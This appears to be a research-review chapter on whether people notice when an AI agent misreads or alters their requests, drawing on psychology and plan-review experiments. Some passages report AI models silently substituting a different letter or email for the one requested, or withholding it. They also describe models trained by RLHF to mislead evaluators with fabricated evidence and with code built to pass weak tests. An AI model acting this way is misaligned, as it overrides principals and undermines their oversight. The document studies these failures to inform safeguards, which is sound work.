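The experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) is the closest to an agent's daily work. Participants gave an AI assistant an instruction, read what it wrote and decided whether to send it.

Yang recruited 360 adults in the United States and put them in charge of an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. They ranked their three best reasons for supporting the company, wrote a letter with an AI assistant urging six other investors to join, and sent it. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor pulled out $6,000. All 360 participants then chose to withdraw their whole investment, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to prepare a cancellation letter. Yang had scripted all the assistant's replies instead of using a real model.

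The assistant wrote 60 participants the cancellation letter they had asked for, and wrote another 60 a letter that only suspended the investment. The full letter appeared in the chat, but nothing marked the change. Participants could send the letter, hold it back or ask for changes, but they couldn't edit it themselves. If they said the letter should announce an exit, the assistant wrote a proper cancellation. If they complained only about tone or wording, it wrote a tidier letter that still suspended the investment.

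| Result | Letter as requested (60 people) | Substituted letter (60 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a cancellation letter | 53 | 7 |
| Sent a suspension letter | 0 | 45 |
| Sent nothing | 7 | 8 |
| Said afterwards that they wanted suspension | 26 | 42 |

Three quarters of the people who received the wrong letter sent it. The other 25% corrected it or held it back and were counted as detecting the error, against a false alarm rate of 12% among people who received the right letter. That detection rate is generous. Almost as many people sent nothing when the letter was correct as when it was wrong, so only the seven corrections clearly show that someone noticed the error.

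The 45 people may not all have missed the substitution. After the letters had been sent, Yang asked everyone what they now wanted, and 11 of the 45 still said cancellation. These 11 are the most likely to have missed it, since they asked for one thing, sent another and still wanted the first. But some of them may have noticed the difference and not cared, because the investment was imaginary.

The other 34 said they wanted suspension. They may have read the letter and decided that suspending was wiser, or they may already have had doubts before it arrived. They may also have missed the change and later taken the letter as a record of what they wanted, much as people in the choice blindness experiments defended opinions they hadn't held. This last explanation is plausible because Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness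 Paradigm*, describe earlier findings that people come to like an option more within seconds of receiving it in place of their real choice. Yang acknowledges that these explanations can't be separated by asking only after the letters had gone.

Of the 60 people who received the right letter, 26 said afterwards that they wanted suspension, although the assistant had done as they asked. At most seven of the 26 had held the letter back, so at least 19 sent a cancellation and then said they would rather have suspended. Many participants had no settled wish. The substituted letter raised the number who wanted suspension from 26 to 42, which suggests that it changed what about 16 people in 60 wanted, whether or not they noticed the substitution. Many of the 34 might have ended up wanting suspension anyway.

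The plot probably contributed to this. Participants argued for the investment in public and then abandoned it because of a turn in the story. All 360 made the same choice, so the scenario probably determined it. A founder cancelling a real contract would have their own reasons and something to lose.

On a seven-point scale, participants who received the substituted letter rated how much the assistant had questioned their decision at 2.6, compared with 2.5 among those who received the right letter, so the substitution seemed to them like ordinary help. In four other versions, before drafting anything, the assistant openly challenged the decision or asked whether the participant wanted its view. Between 47% and 61% of those participants sent a letter, compared with 88% of those whose assistant complied. All the letters sent in these four versions were proper cancellations, but the script guaranteed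 this by having the assistant produce the right letter as soon as the participant repeated the instruction.

Yang's scripted assistant overrode a clear instruction rather than misreading it, but a person reading the letter would see the same words if an agent had mistaken "cancel" for "suspend". Real models can also change an instruction in this way. In a separate test of six models, each discussed a planned stock market listing with a simulated founder, who then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email to the board. In 36 of 90 runs the model wrote an email that paused or delayed the listing instead, in only nine it wrote what the founder had asked for, and in the other 45 it withheld the email. Yang designed the conversation to make the final instruction conflict with the earlier discussion, so the figures don't show how often such changes happen in ordinary use.

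### When the restatement is ambiguous

In all these experiments, the altered record contradicted what the person had chosen or said. In the branch plan, however, a principal could read their own meaning into the word "branches" and so see no contradiction.

The psychologist Boaz Keysar called the underlying error the illusory transparency of intention. People who know what a speaker means tend to see that meaning in the words and to assume that others will see it too. In his experiments in the 1990s, readers learned that a man had a bad meal at a restaurant a colleague had recommended, and that he then told her it was marvellous. These readers tended to expect her to hear the sarcasm, although she didn't know the meal had been bad and his words alone didn't reveal it.

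A principal can make this mistake both when typing the request, by thinking it clearer than it is, and when reading the restatement, by taking an ambiguous word in the sense they had in mind. The second case extends Keysar's finding, since his readers were judging what another person would understand, not approving an account of their own wishes. If the extension holds, knowing what they want helps principals catch a restatement that contradicts it but makes an ambiguous one harder to catch. An agent that repeats the principal's own words would also be a poor safeguard, because the principal already believes those words are clear.

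### Whether a firm goal would help

Someone with a firm, concrete goal should be better at noticing a change than a volunteer comparing faces, and some evidence supports this. In the Swedish survey, the further a participant's rating was from the midpoint, the more likely they were to notice when it was reversed. But reversing a 9 makes a bigger change than reversing a 6, so the size of the change may have mattered more than the strength of the opinion. The Argentinian online study avoids most of this problem because the altered answers all landed close to the midpoint. Its participants also caught more alterations to opinions they held strongly. They did better, too, on subjects important to their side's case, such as social programmes for government supporters and corruption for the opposition.

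People who agree very strongly with a statement can often be tricked, although Rieznik and colleagues conclude that this is almost impossible. In their own face-to-face experiment, the detection rate rose from 14% at the weakest agreement to only 40% at the strongest. In Sweden, 31% of reversals went undetected even when the participant had chosen the end of the scale.

Having a definite opinion on the exact point that has changed seems to help people notice the change more than caring about the subject in general does. Hall and colleagues found that people who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at catching reversals. Grassi and colleagues told some participants that correct choices would improve their chance of entering a prize draw. This made no detectable difference, though both groups said they were already well motivated. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice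 Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports another negative result in its title.

This limits how far a firm goal protects a principal. A founder may be completely sure about leaving an investment but have no opinion about when to leave or whom to tell first. If the agent gets "leave" wrong, the founder will probably object. If it gets the date wrong, the founder is in much the same position as Wu's workers, even though the founder cares a great deal about the task as a whole and the date may turn out to be important.

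The other reason for optimism is that people shown a restatement are openly asked to check it, whereas most of these experiments hid that there was anything to check. Johansson and colleagues were sure that most of their participants would have spotted the swaps at once if told to look for them. They didn't test this, and inviting people to make corrections helps less than they expected a warning to. The Argentinian website asked about each answer in turn, and Yang's participants had to approve the letter before it went out, but neither study warned people that the text might be wrong. A stronger warning might catch more errors, but it could also cause false alarms. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people very confidently rejected the outcome they wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action.

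## Experiments on polished wording and judgments of correctness

The people who sent the wrong cancellation letter or defended opinions they didn't hold were reading ordinary, well-formed text. Those experiments didn't compare smooth wording with rough wording, so they can't show whether smooth wording contributed. Other psychologists have tested this by making sentences easier or harder to read and asking people whether they are true. People believe the easier sentences slightly more. Experiments with AI-written answers found larger effects, but these came mostly from length, stated confidence and plausible arguments.

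### Ease and repetition as signs of truth

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. They varied only the text colour, showing some statements in clearly visible colours (blue or red) and others in fainter ones such as yellow. Participants judged the faint statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clear ones significantly more often. Text colour has nothing to do with where a city is, so participants had apparently taken ease of reading as a sign of truth. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual results spread around their average).

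Repeating a statement has a larger effect. People are more likely to judge a statement true if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory-truth effect. When Dechêne and colleagues pooled 70 studies in 2010, the average effect was about 0.49 standard deviations. The effect occurs even with nonsense such as "A ma is bigger than an omp". The usual explanation is that a statement is easier to read the second time, and people take this ease as a sign that it is true.

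A restatement often repeats the principal's own words. In the branch plan, "old, unused branches" repeats two of the four words in the request. The restatement may therefore feel right to the principal because it is familiar, even if the agent misunderstood "branches". This is an inference from experiments on trivia and product claims, in which no participants were checking a description of what they themselves wanted.

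Judging whether claims are true when first seeing them can remove the repetition effect. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) report two experiments in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*. In the first, 527 people read 60 claims about invented brands. After a short break for arithmetic, they rated the truth of those claims and of 60 new ones, and rated the repeated claims as truer. In the second, participants judged the truth of each claim when they first saw it, and later rated repeated and new claims as equally true.

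Asking for a judgment on an approval screen may not offer the same protection. In the first experiment, participants judged truth on the second encounter, and repetition swayed them unless they had also judged the claims on the first. A principal first encounters the words while typing the request, when few people stop to ask whether it is clear. If the comparison holds, a question at the approval stage comes too late to remove the effect of familiarity. Bell and colleagues also note that the protection appears when true and false statements are equally common, whereas most plans are probably sound.

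People have some reason to take ease of reading as a sign of truth. In a series of experiments with 712 people in total, participants rated statements they knew to be true as easier to read than statements they knew to be false, and correct sums as easier to read than incorrect ones. But when they didn't know whether statements were true, they found the true ones no easier to read than the false ones, so ease reflected what they already believed.

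This could help a principal a little, because a restatement that contradicts what they meant might read slightly less smoothly, but it wouldn't help them notice an ambiguous one. Writing quality is also likely to be a poorer guide to an agent's understanding than to a colleague's, because a colleague who only half understands often writes a hesitant or muddled summary.

Reviewers might learn to distrust plans that are easy to read after a few bad experiences. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught people to associate ease of reading with falsehood. People were slower to stop associating ease with truth when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. By analogy, a reviewer who has been misled may learn to distrust a polished layout sooner than a plan that repeats the wording of their own request.

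### A wrong name in a familiar question

Most people who are asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", although they know that the man in the story was Noah. Erickson and Mattson described this error, the Moses illusion, in 1981. The question makes sense except for one wrong word, and readers already have the knowledge needed to catch it. The same is true of a reviewer who fails to notice that an AI misread their intent, so that failure is more like the Moses illusion than like misjudging the location of a Chilean city.

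According to the best-supported explanation, people check a sentence in two stages. They first compare it roughly with what they know, and inspect it carefully only if something seems not to match. Moses passes the rough check because he, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure who received divine commands involving water. People notice the error if the question names Nixon instead.

A misreading might therefore be hardest to spot when it is close to what the principal meant. Remote branches are very similar to local ones, so a principal could skim past the word "remote" even if the plan included it. A plan to delete old customer accounts would be a much worse misreading, but the principal would probably notice it at once.

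Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, note that the illusion persists when experimenters warn people about distorted questions or even ask them to find the distortions. They therefore reject the explanation that readers notice the error and politely answer the question they think the speaker meant, much as some participants in the choice blindness experiments noticed a swap and kept quiet. Warnings may also help people checking restatements less than one would hope.

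Song and Schwarz then tested whether a harder-to-read font would make people more careful. They gave 32 students two questions, either in plain black Arial or in a grey script font, and told everyone to write "can't say" if a question made no sense when taken literally. Their example asked why President Ford had to resign, which he didn't. Even so, 15 of the 17 students who read the Moses question in the plain font answered "two", and only one wrote "can't say". Of the 15 who read it in the grey script, 8 answered "two" and 6 wrote "can't say".

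In plan-review terms, the detection rate rose from 6% to 40% with the harder font. The other question, which had no error, asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. The share of students who correctly answered Switzerland fell from 88% to 53%. Nobody rejected that question as faulty, so strictly speaking there were no false alarms. The harder font seems to have made students doubt their first answer, whether it was right or wrong.

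In a second experiment, 60 students answered a question about what swallowed Joshua (in the Bible, Jonah is the one swallowed). The share who answered "whale" or "fish" fell from 47% in the plain font to 23% in the harder-to-read one. The share who wrote "can't say" rose from 23% to 40%, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance in such a small group.

### Failed attempts to make people think harder

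Later attempts to repeat the Moses result disagree.

| Study | People | Warned about faulty questions | Answered "two", easy font | Answered "two", hard font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Schwarz | 32 | Yes | 88% | 53% |
| Allen and colleagues | 51 | Yes | 92% | 69% |
| Meyer and colleagues | 539 | No | 69% | 66% |

The second row comes from a student project by Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024), *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*. Its result was only just statistically significant, and the students changed some of their rules for handling answers after collecting the data. The third comes from Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*. They questioned 539 people waiting for fireworks in Boston, a large enough sample that they would almost certainly have detected a difference as large as those in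 the two smaller studies.

Meyer and colleagues didn't tell people to look out for faulty questions, while the other two studies did. A harder font might help only readers who already know that something may be wrong, or the results of the two small studies may have been due to chance. An experiment with several hundred people that varied both the warning and the font could settle this.

Later research has given little support to the broader claim that hard-to-read text improves reasoning. The claim became famous through a 2007 experiment in which 40 Princeton students answered three maths problems that each had a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10. Students who had the problems in a hard-to-read font averaged 2.45 correct answers, compared with 1.90 for the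 others.

Meyer and colleagues combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Across more than 7,000 people, participants solved an average of 1.43 of the three problems in the normal font and 1.42 in the harder one. The harder font's advantage in the original experiment had come entirely from one problem, which an unusually small share of the normal-font group had solved. Where the researchers measured time, people took slightly longer with the harder font (53 seconds instead of 50), but they reasoned no better. A reviewer who spends longer on a page may likewise just be having trouble reading it.

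The same 2007 paper reported that hard-to-read fonts help people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. According to FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, a large project called Many Labs 2 found no such benefit in 2018. The original effect was 0.64 standard deviations, and the new estimate was −0.03. Korn, Ries and colleagues tested whether hard-to-read fonts make people less swayed by how a choice is described. Two of their studies found no reliable effect, while a larger one with 732 people found that the fonts somewhat reduced the influence of the description.

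These failed replications are compatible with Reber and Schwarz's finding, because people may believe easy text slightly more readily without thinking more carefully about difficult text. The replications give developers no reason to make plans on approval screens unpleasant to read.

Ease might even help in some circumstances. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,019 people first did an easy or a difficult task, such as reading a text in simple or pedantic words, and then tried to tell true information from false. People who found the first task easier felt more confident that they could understand current affairs, and more confident people were better at spotting falsehoods. Both links are correlations, so the confident people may simply have known more. The experiment also varied the difficulty of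 the earlier task, not of the statements people judged. A clear introduction to a project might help a reviewer challenge the plan that follows, but this experiment only weakly supports that idea.

### Longer and more confident answers from AI

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how style affects trust by varying the length and expressed doubt of a language model's response while keeping the answer the same. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some questions were multiple-choice, on subjects such as physics, and others were trivia.

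The first experiment used the models' ordinary explanations. To measure how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer was rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. People scored about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities, which the participants couldn't see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations conveyed very little of it.

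In the second experiment, the researchers varied length and stated confidence separately. An answer could begin "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". It came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. People trusted confident answers more than hesitant ones, and long explanations more than short ones.

The longer explanations, at about a hundred words, made people trust the answers more but did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the data moderately favour there being no real difference between the two.

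This experiment is better evidence about length than most, because each participant saw a given question in only one style and the researchers balanced the styles across questions. But they kept only the answer the same across styles, so the argument for it could change. For one physics question, the short confident explanation justified the right answer by wrongly claiming that velocity, rather than momentum, is conserved in collisions. A long explanation also contains more reasons than a short one, so the experiment doesn't show whether people responded to the number of words or to the apparent amount of argument.

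Steyvers and colleagues also simulated an assistant whose stated confidence matches its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings for which the two agreed. In these ratings, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they did with ordinary explanations. However, they were no more accurate when they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves.

Most participants knew little about the multiple-choice subjects. They agreed with the model in 82% of their choices, and when they overrode it, they were right less often than the model had been. They were more like a novice judging a Git command than a principal checking a restatement.

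### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Wording also reflects how developers train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's judgments of a model's answers, usually train a second model to predict those judgments, and then adjust the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will favor. The method rewards answers that people approve of, including wrong ones.

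Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to catch a model's mistakes. They trained two small models, now several generations old, and had people check output from before and after training. They also cite an earlier study by Kabir and colleagues, which compared ChatGPT and Stack Overflow answers to programming questions, as evidence that people approve flawed answers when the answers are wordy.

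In one task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after reading a model's choice and its argument. In the other, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgments. They trained two versions of the question-answering model, one to satisfy predicted judgments of similar answers and one to satisfy the predicted preferences of chatbot users.

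| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong output accepted before training | Wrong output accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures cover only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training. In the first row, the detection rate fell from 59% to 35%. Even this count was lenient, because the researchers treated an evaluator who was exactly 50% confident as having rejected the answer. Training barely improved the models' correctness, but evaluators' overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. A company that tracked only approval would have concluded that its model was getting better.

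The evaluators were not rubber-stamping. They used their full three minutes on the questions, spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), and wrote slightly more tests.

Smooth wording explains only part of the result. The trained question-answering model more often argued for the same answer throughout, while the untrained model sometimes switched from one answer to the other. The trained model also made up more convincing evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with fabricated quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

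Training made the faulty programs harder to read, a change that fluency can't explain. They had fewer clearly separated parts and more tangled logic, so evaluators couldn't easily follow them and relied on tests, which the faulty programs tended to pass. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of a full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, yet only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote.

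The model learned to pass simple tests partly because of the experiment's design. A pilot study had shown that people check programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. They also trained models to be actually correct, and the wrong answers from those models misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward for looking correct rather than training itself.

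Mitchell and colleagues worried that developers would train agents on tired reviewers' approvals. Wen and colleagues studied finished answers, not plans, but their results make that worry more credible. An agent writing a restatement might win approval most easily by repeating the principal's words with a few agreeable details and leaving out anything the principal could dispute.

### Telling polish apart from length, confidence and plausibility

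People often use "fluent" loosely for several different qualities of AI text. In the branch plan, rewriting the third step in clumsy grammar would make it less fluent. Adding a paragraph on the benefits of a short branch list would make the plan longer, and adding "I am sure this is safe" would make it sound more confident. The 90-day limit makes the plan more plausible, because it suggests that someone has thought about which branches people still use. None of this would show the reader whether the branches are local or remote.

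For *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 918 judgments from 154 people, who rated how human and how legitimate news fragments seemed. GPT-4's fragments seemed more human than those of six other models, which the researchers attribute to a "fluency trap". But they did not measure or vary fluency, and a text can seem human without seeming true. Overall, they found no significant difference in perceived legitimacy between human and machine writing. They call for experiments that change features of the text while keeping its content constant.

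Such experiments matter because each quality would need a different remedy. If reviewers trust plans too readily because they are long, agents should write shorter ones. If the cause is stated confidence, agents should express their doubts, though this helps only when they have doubts. If the cause is plausible detail, shortening the plan or softening its tone may change little, because a detail such as the 90-day limit can reassure a reader in a plan of any length.

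## Experiments in which people review AI plans

Someone reading an AI's plan has to judge what the agent will do and whether that would be right, rather than just check the claims in an answer. A few research groups have tested how well people do this, using plans with known faults so that detection and false alarm rates can be calculated. In the largest of these experiments, people distrusted flawed plans no more often than sound ones. But none of the flaws was a misreading of the request, and one of the flawed plans usually worked.

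### Six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 online workers using an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. Each person worked on six requests from an existing dataset: exchange currency, pay off a credit card, book a television repair, set some alarms, book flights and plan a trip to Japan. For each request, the assistant wrote a numbered plan and then turned it into actions in a simulation that involved no real money.

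About half the participants could edit each plan before it ran, and the others could not. Within each half, some approved or corrected every action as the agent proposed it, while the rest let the plan run automatically. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

He and colleagues scored every plan on a five-point scale:

- 1: the plan doesn't cover what the task requires.
- 2: it covers the requirements but breaks the format the agent needs.
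- 3: it covers the requirements, but at least one action doesn't match the intended action in the researchers' reference solution.
- 4: it covers the requirements, but details that an action needs are missing or wrong.
- 5: it covers everything and gives all the necessary details.

Three of the original plans scored 5. The other three scored 2, 3 and 3, and the researchers counted these as flawed.

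Participants said whether they trusted that the plan could produce a correct outcome if carried out. Their trust counted as calibrated if they answered "yes" for a plan that scored 5 or "no" for a plan that scored lower. The average was 0.50, the score expected from random guessing. A participant who trusted all six original plans would also have scored 0.50, because half of them were sound.

Most participants trusted nearly every plan. Among the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans, between 3% and 21% withheld trust from each flawed plan, depending on the plan and the group, and between 3% and 19% withheld it from each sound plan. The average over the three plans of each kind was 13% for both. If withholding trust counts as rejection, these reviewers' detection rate was the same as their false alarm rate, so there is no sign that they could tell flawed plans from sound ones.

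He et al. think the plans misled people by being plausible, since all of them had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. That may be right, but the sound plans had the same structure, and nobody saw a poorly presented version of any plan, so the experiment can't show how much the tidy presentation contributed to misleading people.

### What was wrong with the flawed plans

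The measure of calibrated trust depends on the researchers' scores, which often didn't match what happened when the plans ran. The ranges below cover the two groups that couldn't edit.

| Task | Score of the plan | Participants who trusted it | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 80–89% | 0% |
| Credit card | 3 | 79–89% | 72–78% |
| Television repair | 3 | 90–97% | 42–44% |
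| Alarms | 5 | 94–97% | 89–95% |
| Flights | 5 | 84–87% | 91–98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6–23% |

In the currency task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan lists both transactions with the right amounts but puts them under one main step. The agent performs only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. A tutorial had explained this rule, so an attentive participant could have split the step in two. But a participant who only compared the plan with the request would have found nothing to correct.

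The credit card plan had no step for looking up the full card number, although the user had given only the last five digits. He and colleagues write that the agent couldn't carry out the whole task correctly without that step, but by their own measure the unedited plan ran correctly about three times in four. People who trusted the plan were therefore usually right about the outcome, but the study scored them as wrong.

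The flaw in the television plan was its last step, which was to send the user the reservation number they had asked for. The agent had no tool for sending it, and in the researchers' example it submitted the repair request twice. Participants were supposed to delete the step, but a person checking the plan against the request would have wanted to keep it.

The trip to Japan has the opposite problem. The plan scored 5 and included a step asking the user to choose an itinerary. When the plan ran automatically, the agent chose the itinerary itself, and its choice usually conflicted with the request. The measure rewarded people for trusting a plan that almost always failed, although they couldn't have foreseen the failure by reading it.

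The currency result is the strongest evidence of misplaced trust, because the plan never worked and at least 80% of people expected it could. They misjudged how the agent turns text into actions. That is a weakness in reviewers, but it has little to do with recognising when the agent has misread the user's intent.

The participants weren't principals either, since the requests came from a dataset. One request is for a flight to Amsterdam tomorrow morning, returning tomorrow night, but it also mentions an important meeting next Wednesday. A real traveller who wrote that might have mixed up the dates. The plan books flights for tomorrow, and the researchers scored it as sound because it follows the wording. Participants couldn't tell whether this was the intended trip, because no real traveller had made the request.

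### Watching the plan run and editing it

The same people judged results better than plans. Among those who let the unedited currency plan run automatically, 11% distrusted the plan and 48% distrusted the outcome. Among those who approved each action, the figure rose from 20% to 44%. A missing transaction is easier to notice in a list of completed ones than to predict from a plan that mentions both. Still, more than half of each group trusted the result, although the agent had done only half the job.

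Approving individual actions also helped with the trip to Japan. It raised the share of correct trips from 6% to 23% among people who had the original plan, and from 3% to 22% among those who could edit it, which means it prevented roughly a fifth of the failures. Some reviewers may have corrected the itinerary but the trip still failed at a later step, in which case reviewers noticed the error more often than these figures suggest. This task was the closest in the experiment to a case of misread intent, because the proposed action contradicted the request and reviewers could see that without knowing how the agent worked.

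Editing the plans helped less. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They raised the currency plan's average score from 2.0 to about 2.3, and it then succeeded in 10% to 13% of cases, up from none. But they lowered the average score of the television plan and of all three sound plans. In the alarm task, the unedited plan gave a correct result 89% to 95% of the time, compared with 75% to 82% when people could edit it.

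A bad edit can be worse than an ordinary false alarm, because it breaks a sound plan instead of only delaying the work. The experiment may have encouraged needless edits, since it provided buttons for changing the plan and paid five pence for each high-quality plan. Participants used the delete button 394 times and the button for splitting a step 126 times. Splitting a step would have fixed the currency plan. One participant found planning hard and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". A principal who knows what they want would have a better idea of what to change, but this experiment does not support the hope that letting people edit plans is safe in itself.

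### Puzzles with a known right answer

People review plans much better when they can work out every consequence themselves. In a preliminary study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people each judged eight plans for puzzles in which a robot with two grippers has to carry balls to the right rooms. Two plans came from a classical solver, a search program that returns only correct plans, and six came from GPT-4o. The researchers arranged for half of GPT-4o's plans to be wrong.

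Participants accepted 88% of the solver's plans and wrongly rejected the other 12%, since all of them were correct. They judged 76% of the plans from the basic version of GPT-4o correctly. If they rejected its sound plans at the same 12% rate, they caught about 64% of its faulty ones. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it is far above the 13% in the everyday tasks. Unlike the credit card plan, a puzzle plan can be checked by a patient reader who follows the robot from room to room and sees where the balls end up, because the puzzle's rules define exactly what each move does.

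In another version, participants picked one of two lines in the plan and GPT-4o rewrote everything from that line onwards. Their trust in the planner averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85 for the basic version, but they judged slightly fewer of the rewritten plans correctly (69% instead of 76%). Chen and colleagues suggest that people may trust a plan more because they had a chance to revise it, even though the same model does the planning.

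The evidence for this idea is weak, as neither difference was statistically significant. The trust ratings also aren't quite comparable, because participants gave the 3.85 rating just after learning whether the basic version's plan was right, but weren't told whether the rewritten plans were right. Within the rewriting version, trust rose only from 4.12 to 4.45. The idea is still worth testing with real agents, since someone who sends back the branch plan and receives a version with 180 days instead of 90 may feel that they have reviewed it properly.

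Chen and colleagues also found that explanations raised accuracy to 88%. But these explanations revealed whether the plan was right before people judged it, for example that it was wrong because the robot never moved one of the balls. The researchers knew the answer when they produced the explanations, and an agent that has misread a request can't supply one like that.

### Checking formal specifications

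A stricter notation might expose faults that ordinary wording may hide. A formal specification states in logic what a system must and must not do, and computer scientists often say such specifications are easy for people to interpret. *STL* ("Surprisingly Tricky Logic"; Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that made such claims and found that none had tested them on anyone but the papers' own authors.

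They then ran their own test with 62 people and a simplified game of capture the flag. Each person saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification for the blue team's movements, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan could satisfy it and still lose. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer.

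Participants were right 45% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. They leaned towards approval, usually recognising a valid specification but being wrong more than half the time when a specification allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped once they found one winning plan, even though one such plan shows only that blue can win. People who approve a sensible-looking plan for an agent may be taking the same shortcut, by checking only that some reading of it does what they want.

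The specifications appeared as formulas, decision trees or indented English text. People preferred the English but were no more accurate with it, so the notation wasn't the whole difficulty. Tools such as Kiro write requirements in a fixed pattern, which may likewise make them more pleasant to read without making them easier to check.

People who knew more about formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses these specifications, tended to score somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28). But the 13 most familiar participants didn't differ reliably from the others in how often they answered "valid". They were also very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong, while the less familiar participants were slightly less confident when wrong. The expert group was small, though, and few of its members check specifications by hand in their normal work.

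Siu and colleagues also describe older experiments by Vinter and colleagues on computer scientists trained in the specification language Z. When a specification referred to things in the real world, these experts slipped into everyday reasoning instead of following the logic. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

Writing a specification seems to be harder than reading one. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) tested students and specialists on a related logic. Participants translated formulas into English fairly well but made many mistakes when translating English into formulas. The paper points out that software will enforce whatever the user has written, even if the user wanted something else. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the part of the data in which participants judged whether a sequence of events fitted a formula. They found that even these trained participants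 did worse when the sequence didn't fit.

The capture-the-flag players approved too readily even though they knew exactly what they were trying to achieve. But a logical specification for a robot is much harder to think through than a four-step plan to delete branches, so their error rate is weak evidence of how often people would miss a fault in ordinary plans.

### Faults that look like misread requirements

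In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 participants review plans and drafts for five writing tasks. A cognitive forcing function is a step in a program that makes people stop and think before they continue. GPT-4o produced all the plans and drafts in advance. The researchers planted faults in the plans, and these faults were meant to look like an AI's natural mistakes. Each draft followed its plan, so a fault in the plan carried over into the draft.

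Ghosh and colleagues put one fault in each of three plans. The plan for analysing product reviews had an unsuitable step, the plan for reorganising a city council's minutes left out an essential step, and the plan for summarising a news article included irrelevant steps. The researchers designed faults that could reasonably result from misinterpreting the task's requirements, overgeneralising or reasoning incompletely.

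Participants rated how ready the work was, answered questions about the plan if their group was given any, rated the work again and wrote feedback for the AI. The researchers counted a fault as noticed only if the feedback identified it. This is a better measure than counting refusals, because participants can refuse a plan over something other than the fault.

One group answered no questions. Another chose a step and said what the AI must have assumed in writing it. A third picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed, and a fourth did both. People's feedback was less accurate on the faulty plans than on the sound ones. The group asked about assumptions missed the fewest faults, and the group asked "what if" missed the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed reliably from the group that answered no questions.

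Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions works best, but their second analysis seems to contradict this. After adjusting for the task and for participants' characteristics, it gives a predicted accuracy of 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for the group without questions and 58% for the "what if" group. The order of all four groups is reversed from the first analysis, and the faulty plans now appear easier to judge than the sound ones. The researchers call the two analyses consistent. Such a complete reversal could happen if one analysis had counted correct judgments as errors, but that is only a guess. Until somebody resolves the discrepancy, the experiment can't show whether the questions help.

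In separate interviews with 12 people, one interviewee skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, they went back to a step in the plan and noticed that it relied on information the AI didn't have. Five of the 12 turned to the draft first, four began with the plan, and three used the plan mainly for reference. When an agent asks for approval before doing anything, the reviewer has no draft to check.

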